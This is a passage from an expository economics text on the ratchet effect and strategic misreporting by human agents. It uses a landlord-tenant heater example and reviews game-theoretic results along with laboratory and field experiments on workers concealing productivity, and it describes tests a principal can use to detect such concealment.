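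Their recursion gives the saving for any number of weeks. Over a year, the landlord would save about 42 dollars with the promise, compared with 130 with full commitment. Her first offer would be about 8.40 dollars, which is more than most tenants need, but only those with gaps below about 1 dollar would accept it. The rest would refuse and wait for a higher offer. The promise removes the ratchet effect, but it doesn't stop the offer from rising after a refusal.

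If the arrangement has no fixed end and both sides discount the future equally, the promise makes the repeated game equivalent to bargaining over a single sale of all the weeks, because once the tenant accepts, the same price applies in every later week. At a discount factor of 0.99, the landlord saves a total of about 45 dollars in one equilibrium, compared with 250 under full commitment. In that equilibrium, the tenant's cutoff depends only on the current offer, and he expects offers to improve quickly.

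Other equilibria are much better for her. Results by Ausubel and Deneckere, which Devanur and colleagues apply to repeated sales, imply that when both sides are patient enough, she could save anywhere from almost nothing to nearly as much as she would with full commitment. In the better equilibria, she raises her offers very slowly to protect her reputation. If she ever raised them faster, the tenant would expect more generous offers soon and hold out for them. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the two sides will settle on one of these equilibria.

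### Several agents who watch each other

A principal can also develop a reputation among several agents if each sees how the principal treats the others. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024), in *Turning the Ratchet*, study a principal who deals with a very large number of agents and can commit only to the current period's terms. Only some of the agents are efficient. The principal can promise good future terms to an efficient agent who reveals his type. If the principal later breaks that promise, every agent sees it, and those who haven't yet revealed their types never will.

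This punishment works only if the principal still has something to learn. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that when the best arrangement for patient players involves any revelation, some efficient agents reveal themselves in every period, and all of them do so eventually. If there were a last group to reveal itself, the principal would have no reason to keep its promises to that group. Its members would expect this and not reveal themselves.

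The terms for an agent who reveals himself have two phases. In the first, he does more work than would be efficient and earns a profit, and both the work and the payment decline over time. In the second, the principal pays him only his cost and keeps the whole gain. As in the landlord's two-week plan, the principal wants to pay the reward as early as possible because it might break a promise to pay later. But if it paid the whole reward at once, an inefficient agent would pretend to be efficient, take the money and leave, so it has to spread the reward over several periods. This solves the problem in the landlord's three-week example, where she couldn't credibly promise any reward after the first week.

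Whether revelation is possible depends on a comparison between two quantities. If the principal keeps its promises for one more period, it learns the types of some more agents and can profit from them later. In return, it has to pay the agents who are still in their reward phase. For very patient players, revelation occurs if

G > L · ln[R / (R − P)]

for some amount of work in the reward phase, and doesn't occur if the left side is smaller for every amount. The letters stand for the following:

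- G is how much more the principal earns each period from an agent it knows to be efficient than from an inefficient one.
- P is what an efficient agent can earn each period by hiding his type.
- R is the most profit the principal can give him in one reward period without attracting inefficient agents.
- L is how much the principal gives up in each reward period by not yet exploiting him.

The logarithm measures how long the reward phase lasts, after discounting. It is small when R is much larger than P, because the principal can then deliver what it owes quickly.

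Ekmekci and colleagues illustrate the condition with a principal who values q units of work at 2√q and an inefficient agent whose cost is 3 per unit. If an efficient agent's cost is 2, G is about 0.17 and the right side can be as low as 0.14, so the agents reveal themselves. If the efficient agent's cost is 2.5, G falls to about 0.07 and the right side is never below about 0.085, so they all stay hidden. Revelation is easier when the two types' costs are further apart, even though an efficient agent then has more to gain by hiding.

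The result assumes that efficient agents aren't too common. In the example with costs of 2 and 3, less than two thirds of agents must be efficient. Ekmekci and colleagues also consider only arrangements in which efficient agents come forward over time, and they leave open whether the principal could do better with another kind.

A landlord with a large building could use the same idea, provided her tenants tell each other how she treats them. But a fixed group of ten tenants wouldn't be enough if everyone is patient. After the last tenant had revealed himself, she would have nothing more to learn and would cut her offers to everyone. The last tenant would therefore refuse to reveal himself. That would make the ninth the last, so he would refuse too, and so on back to the first.

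New arrivals prevent this unravelling. If new tenants replace those who leave, the landlord always has someone new to learn about and a reason to protect her reputation. With fast enough turnover, revelation is possible even when the condition above fails, because she gains little by exploiting a tenant who will soon leave and would lose much more if newcomers stopped trusting her.

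## Finding out whether an agent is planning ahead

The landlord usually has to choose a policy before she knows whether her tenant plans ahead. In the heater example, suppose a share s of low-gap tenants plan ahead. The reactive plan that offers 2 dollars first and 6 after a refusal costs her an average of 10 + 6s dollars over two weeks. A constant offer costs 12, so the reactive plan is cheaper only if s is below one third.

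Over a year, she can tolerate much more misreporting: the reactive plan is cheaper unless more than about 96% of low-gap tenants misreport. A false refusal costs her one week of heating, after which she pays the 6 dollars she would have paid anyway, whereas an honest acceptance saves her 4 dollars every week. She needs only a rough idea of how many tenants plan ahead.

### What the case for myopia covers

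Reddi and Brunskill assume myopia on the grounds that agents may not know their own preferences or be able to answer questions. These are good reasons to learn from responses instead of asking, but they don't show that agents ignore the future. Someone in denial about how much he dislikes exercise can still notice that saying no brings a better offer. A baby can't work out a plan, but it may learn to refuse if a better reward regularly follows a refusal.

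The assumption that an agent doesn't plan ahead is most plausible when the agent has too few rounds to notice a pattern, or can't connect its responses with later offers. Reddi and Brunskill have in mind practical uses involving people such as tenants, office employees and holders of health insurance. Many of them will deal with the same principal for months or years, and can compare experiences with others in the same position. Experiments would be needed to find out whether they plan ahead.

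### Concealment in the laboratory

Most of the relevant experiments test for the ratchet effect in paid work. Holding back output resembles refusing an attractive offer, since the worker gives up money now to get better terms later.

In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), published as *Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (2018), Cardella and Depew had 229 participants at a Texas university assemble fundraising letters for the alumni association. Each person worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents a letter in the first. For one group, the rate stayed at 20 cents in the second period. For another, it fell to 10 cents if the worker had completed more than 29 letters in the first. The workers knew the rule before they started.

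Workers with the fixed rate completed an average of 34.6 letters in the first period and 44.7 in the second. If someone that productive had faced the possible cut, stopping at 29 letters would have cost him $1.12 in the first period and earned him an extra $4.47 in the second.

In two further conditions, the second rate depended on the output of a group of seven. All seven took the cut if at least four of them passed 29 letters. In one of these conditions, the workers could talk privately for three minutes before they began. The first-period results were:

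| Second-period rate | Workers | Average output | Share completing 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| Depends on the worker's own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| Depends on the group's output | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| Depends on the group's output, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

The first two rows give a rough estimate of how many people plan ahead. If workers in the two conditions were equally capable, about 76% of those facing an individual cut could have passed 29 letters, but only 29% did. So about 62% of the workers who could have passed 29 letters concealed it. The other 38% or so gave up an easy gain, even though the rule was explicit and took effect only ten minutes later. With the same share of planners among her low-gap tenants, the heater landlord would pay $13.70 over two weeks, more than with a constant offer.

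This experiment measures how agents respond to a policy they know, because the experimenters fixed the rule in advance. In other experiments, a second participant plays the principal, and the results have been less consistent. Cardella and Depew describe one by Chaudhuri (1998), in which the principal set a quota and the agent chose how much to produce. Most agents revealed their productivity in the first period. But the principals seldom raised the quota for productive agents, so the agents had little reason to hide their productivity.

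Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu (1999) found significant concealment among participants who included managers of Chinese firms and students. Participants playing high-productivity firms tended to produce less than was best for them in the first period, to avoid a more demanding target in the second.

#### Competition, groups and stakes

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment in which a worker chose high or low output and the firm then effectively chose how much rent to charge him. Without competition, a substantial number of high-ability workers hid their ability by choosing low output in the first period. Competition nearly eliminated this concealment. If other firms can bid for a worker who reveals that he is able, his own firm can't easily worsen his terms. The heater tenant lacks this protection because no other landlord will pay him to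 switch off this heater.

In Cardella and Depew's group condition, each worker could hope that others would hold back while he worked at full speed. Output was close to that of workers with a fixed rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. After three minutes of talk, more than half of the workers stayed at or below 29 letters, although they couldn't see each other's output or enforce an agreement. A landlord might therefore get more honest answers by basing one offer for a whole building on all her tenants' responses, but not if they discuss it first. The experiment used only groups of seven, so it doesn't show how group size matters. Cardella and Depew also note that counting how many workers pass a threshold may make collusion easier than using the group's total or average output.

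The two-round test predicts more concealment when the first round matters less than what follows. Baghirov (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, found this in an online experiment with a slightly different game, in which an agent with the wrong preferences can behave well at first so that the principal keeps hiring him. The smaller the stakes in the early periods, the stronger the agent's incentive to protect his reputation. A landlord who opens with a very low offer to limit her risk also gives the agent little to lose by falsely refusing it.

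### Two field experiments with different results

Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, tested a policy much like the landlord's, in which pay would rise after a poor response. They worked with a company that pays its employees per tree planted and sets a higher rate for difficult ground. The manager chose two pairs of similar blocks of land. On one block in each pair, he committed to 16 cents a tree. On the other, he told the planters that he hadn't had time to inspect the ground and would raise the rate if they planted less than on the first block during a trial of two or three days. The increase would also apply to trees already planted. The planters didn't know they were in an experiment.

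After allowing for the weather, Bellemare and Shearer estimate that output was 19% lower when the manager hadn't committed to the rate. The planters had more to gain on the larger block, where they expected to work for ten days, than on the smaller one, where they expected to work for five. Output fell by about 15% on the smaller block and by 571 trees a day on the larger one. The larger block's fall is 31% of the average under commitment, although the paper gives it as 30% in one place and 39.6% in another.

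These estimates come from crews of eight and fifteen people, with one pair of blocks for each length of job. The jobs also differed in weather and crew size, so the comparison between them is weaker evidence than the overall fall.

Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, found almost no concealment in a much larger experiment. They randomly assigned 1,294 new warehouse workers to one of two bonus schemes. Under one, working faster now would raise the target speed for later bonuses. That scheme reduced output by only 0.1%, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.5% among those with the most to gain from slowing down. According to their model, workers who fully understood the scheme would have reduced output by at least 5.5%.

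The workers did care about money, since output had risen by 12.5% when the firm added bonuses with fixed targets to an hourly wage. A lack of time to learn was not the whole problem. A second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, found a reduction of only 1%, and the increase over those months was small and not statistically significant.

Abeler and colleagues attribute the weak response mainly to the complexity of the scheme. Its consequences were expressed as changes in a target instead of amounts of money, it affected how much future effort would earn, and it varied for reasons unrelated to the worker's speed. To test this explanation, they gave the same workers an online task with either a similarly complex scheme or a simple one. Under the complex scheme, 19% mentioned the effect on later pay when describing the best strategy, and behaviour changed only slightly in response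 to that effect. Under the simple one, 44% mentioned it, and behaviour was close to what the model predicts for fully rational workers. Feedback strengthened the response to the simple scheme but did little for the complex one.

The researchers also used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short questions that people tend to get wrong if they overlook the less obvious parts of a problem. Under both schemes, workers with lower scores responded less to the effect on later pay. In another experiment with different online workers, each of the three complications made people behave more as if this effect didn't exist.

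This may explain why the tree planters behaved so differently. They only had to understand that planting less would raise the rate. The heater tenant's calculation is just as simple, so the warehouse results give the landlord little reason to trust him. She could make her policy harder to understand, but then she would be relying on her tenants' confusion. Abeler and colleagues estimate that even a little confusion can change behaviour a lot, so a tenant might suddenly start to exploit the policy once he understands it almost completely.

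The strength of the principal's reaction matters too. In *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) studied a Chilean drinks company that reorganised its sales force. They estimate that sales rose by an average of 19% when the link between past sales and future demands weakened by one standard deviation. The response depended on how strong the link had been, which they suggest may partly explain why field studies disagree.

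### Why the tenant's answers don't settle the question

An experiment can show how common planning ahead is among other people, but the landlord wants to know whether her own tenant is doing it. His responses depend on both his reservation gap and his patience. She can see neither, which is why she couldn't detect the misreport in the heater example.

More responses don't necessarily help. Take the landlord's three-week plan for the cooler flat, which rises from 10 dollars to 15 and then 20 after refusals. Suppose the tenant refuses 10, then accepts 15 in both remaining weeks. Accepting 10 from the start would have been at least as good for him unless his gap is above 10 − 5(γ + γ²). Holding out for 20 would have been better if his gap is above 15 − 5γ. His responses therefore fit these gaps:

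| Discount factor | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 15.00 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 12.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 |

If the tenant is myopic, his gap is between 10 and 15 dollars. If he is completely patient, it is between 0 and 10. The same three answers lead to two ranges that meet only at 10, and the landlord can't choose between them without knowing γ. She could use her prior to judge which combination is more likely, but her conclusion would depend heavily on what she assumed about his patience.

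Cardella and Depew's data have the same limitation. Of the 45 workers who faced an individual cut, 32 completed 29 letters or fewer. Judging by the workers with a fixed rate, about 11 would have done so anyway. The other 21 or so were probably holding back, but the totals don't show which workers they were. The cluster just below the threshold helps a little, since 36% of workers in this condition completed exactly 28 or 29 letters, compared with 2% of those with a fixed rate. Someone who stopped at 28 is therefore more likely to have been holding back than someone who stopped at 20.

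### Testing for misreports

To separate patience from preference, the landlord has to change what the tenant can gain by misreporting while keeping the current offer the same.

#### Repeating a refused offer in the last round

With a single tenant, she can repeat an offer he has refused, at a point when his answer can no longer influence later offers. Suppose the heater tenant refuses 2 dollars in the first week and accepts 6 in the second. She then tells him that the third week will be the last, and offers 2 again. He refuses if his gap is 5.50 and accepts if it is 0.50. If he accepts, she learns that his first refusal was a misreport, provided that his gap hasn't changed.

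The cost of this test depends on what she already believes. If she is sure that his gap is high, she expects to pay 10 dollars for heating instead of 6 for his cooperation, so the test costs her 4 dollars. If she thinks both types would have refused the first offer, she still considers a low gap as likely as a high one. Offering 2 dollars then costs her 6 on average, the same as offering 6, so the test is free. The test also gives the tenant no new reason to misreport earlier, as long as he expects the final offer to be 2 dollars whatever he does.

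The last week must really be the last, because a tenant who thinks his landlord will use his answer to set next year's offers has a reason to refuse again. He may also refuse to avoid admitting that he misled her. After the manager raised their rate to 20 cents, the tree planters on the larger block planted an average of 1,649 trees a day, fewer than the 1,821 they had planted at 16 cents. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may have feared the consequences of revealing that they had held back. A second refusal is therefore weaker evidence that the tenant was honest than an acceptance would be that he had misreported earlier.

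The result comes too late to save money with this tenant, but it can help the landlord choose a policy for the next one.

#### Comparing constant and reactive offers

A landlord with many tenants can divide them into groups at random and compare their answers to the same first offer. Suppose she has 100 heater tenants in each group, half of them with each gap, and that those who plan ahead don't discount the second week. The numbers who accept 2 dollars in the first week would be:

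| What she announces | All truthful | All plan ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One week, at 2 dollars | 50 | 50 |
| Two weeks, at 2 dollars each | 50 | 50 |
| Two weeks, at 2 and then 2 or 6 dollars | 50 | 0 |

If 50 tenants accept in the second group and 30 in the third, about 40% of the low-gap tenants are misreporting, which is above the one-third limit, so the constant offer is cheaper over two weeks. She doesn't need to know anyone's gap for this, because random assignment makes the two groups similar on average.

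The groups have to be fairly large. With 100 tenants in each, a difference of 20 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten in each, the same difference is slightly less than one standard error, and she could easily see it even if everyone were truthful.

If the two groups respond alike, that doesn't prove her tenants are myopic. They may not have understood that refusing would raise the offer, or, like Chaudhuri's participants, they may have had little reason to expect it to matter. She could check their understanding by having someone else ask them how a tenant could earn the most under her policy. Abeler and colleagues asked warehouse workers a similar question, and those who recognised the effect on later pay had also responded more strongly to it at work. The tenants should answer anonymously, because otherwise those who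 understand the policy best will have a reason to pretend they don't.

#### Changing the announced horizon

The landlord can also keep the reactive policy and tell different groups that it will last for different periods. A truthful tenant gives the same first answer regardless. The low-gap tenant refuses 2 dollars if his discount factor is above these limits:

| Announced length | Refuses 2 dollars if γ is above |
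|---|---|
| One week | Never refuses |
| Two weeks | 0.375 |
| Three weeks | 0.29 |
| No fixed end | 0.27 |

If low-gap tenants accept when they expect two weeks but refuse when they expect three, their discount factor γ is between 0.29 and 0.375. Such differences give the landlord some information about γ, which she would need to choose how long to wait between learning from a response and using it. But the limits fall very little after the second week, so she can learn most about this type by comparing one week with two.

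The tenant might also mind giving up the room more when the arrangement is longer. Someone who can do without his spare room for a week may find a year much harder, and would then honestly refuse an offer he would have accepted for a shorter period. The landlord therefore needs a constant-offer group for each length. If acceptance falls equally under both policies as the period gets longer, the tenants' preferences have probably changed. A larger fall under the reactive policy suggests misreporting.

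### When preferences change

If a truthful tenant's gap is fixed, he never refuses 2 dollars and later accepts it. But he might do so if his gap falls, for instance because he no longer works in the spare room. The landlord would then see the same responses from him as from a tenant who had misreported.

Workers' output can rise from one period to the next even when they had no reason to hold back at first. In Cardella and Depew's fixed-rate group, workers produced 29% more in the second period than in the first, probably because they had become faster with practice. An employer could mistake this rise for evidence that they had been holding back. Cardella and Depew also find that workers who did hold back in the first period were less productive later, probably because they had practised less. Concealment can therefore change the ability that a later test is meant to measure.

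Reddi and Brunskill briefly extend their model to preferences that change over time. At certain moments, the threshold may stay where it is or move up or down the list by a fixed number of places, each with a known probability. For simplicity, they assume that the principal knows when these moments occur, though their results don't depend on this assumption. They also limit the number of changes to L.

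Reddi and Brunskill's Theorem 8.1 shows that the principal's problem with one alternate action still reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. The number of states is on the order of K²⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾, where K is the number of incentives and L is the maximum number of times the threshold can change. With 20 incentives, this is 400 states if the threshold never changes, 160,000 if it can change once and 64 million if it can change twice. Reddi and Brunskill expect that a principal could use far fewer states with little loss, because each change is small.

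#### Separating change from misreporting

The last-round test can give wrong results when tenants' gaps change over time. Suppose that 20% of low-gap heater tenants misreport, and that 10% of each type switch to the other gap between the first week and the last. Among 100 tenants under the reactive policy, all 50 with a high gap and 10 of the 50 with a low gap refuse the first offer of 2 dollars. When the landlord offers 2 dollars again in the last week, 14 of these 60 accept. Nine of them misreported in the first week, but the other five were honest both times and accepted because their gap had fallen. If she treated every such acceptance as proof of a misreport, she would be wrong about more than a third of them. She would also miss the one tenant who misreported and whose gap then rose.

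A constant-offer group lets her estimate how many honest tenants change their answers. In a group of 100 who are offered 2 dollars every week, 50 refuse at first, and five of those accept in the last week. Since they had no reason to misreport, their gaps must have changed. The nine additional acceptances under the reactive policy are then evidence of misreporting, although she still can't tell which nine tenants misreported. With only one tenant, she can reduce the problem by repeating the refused offer soon, before his preferences have had much time to change.

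#### Pretending to have changed

Theorem 8.1 still assumes truthful responses, and a policy that adapts to changing preferences gives the agent another way to misreport. Suppose the low-gap tenant has accepted 2 dollars for several weeks and then refuses it. If the landlord believes that his gap is fixed, his answers contradict each other, and she can keep offering 2. If she believes that gaps can change, she will naturally conclude that his has risen and offer 6. He loses 1.50 dollars in the week he refuses and gains an extra 4 dollars each later week.

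If she ignores the refusal, her offer will stay too low whenever the tenant's gap really has risen. She would do better if she knew when the gap could change. If the tenant takes on new work only at the start of each quarter, she can reconsider her offer then and ignore refusals at other times. He would still have a reason to pretend that his gap had risen, but only four times a year instead of every week.
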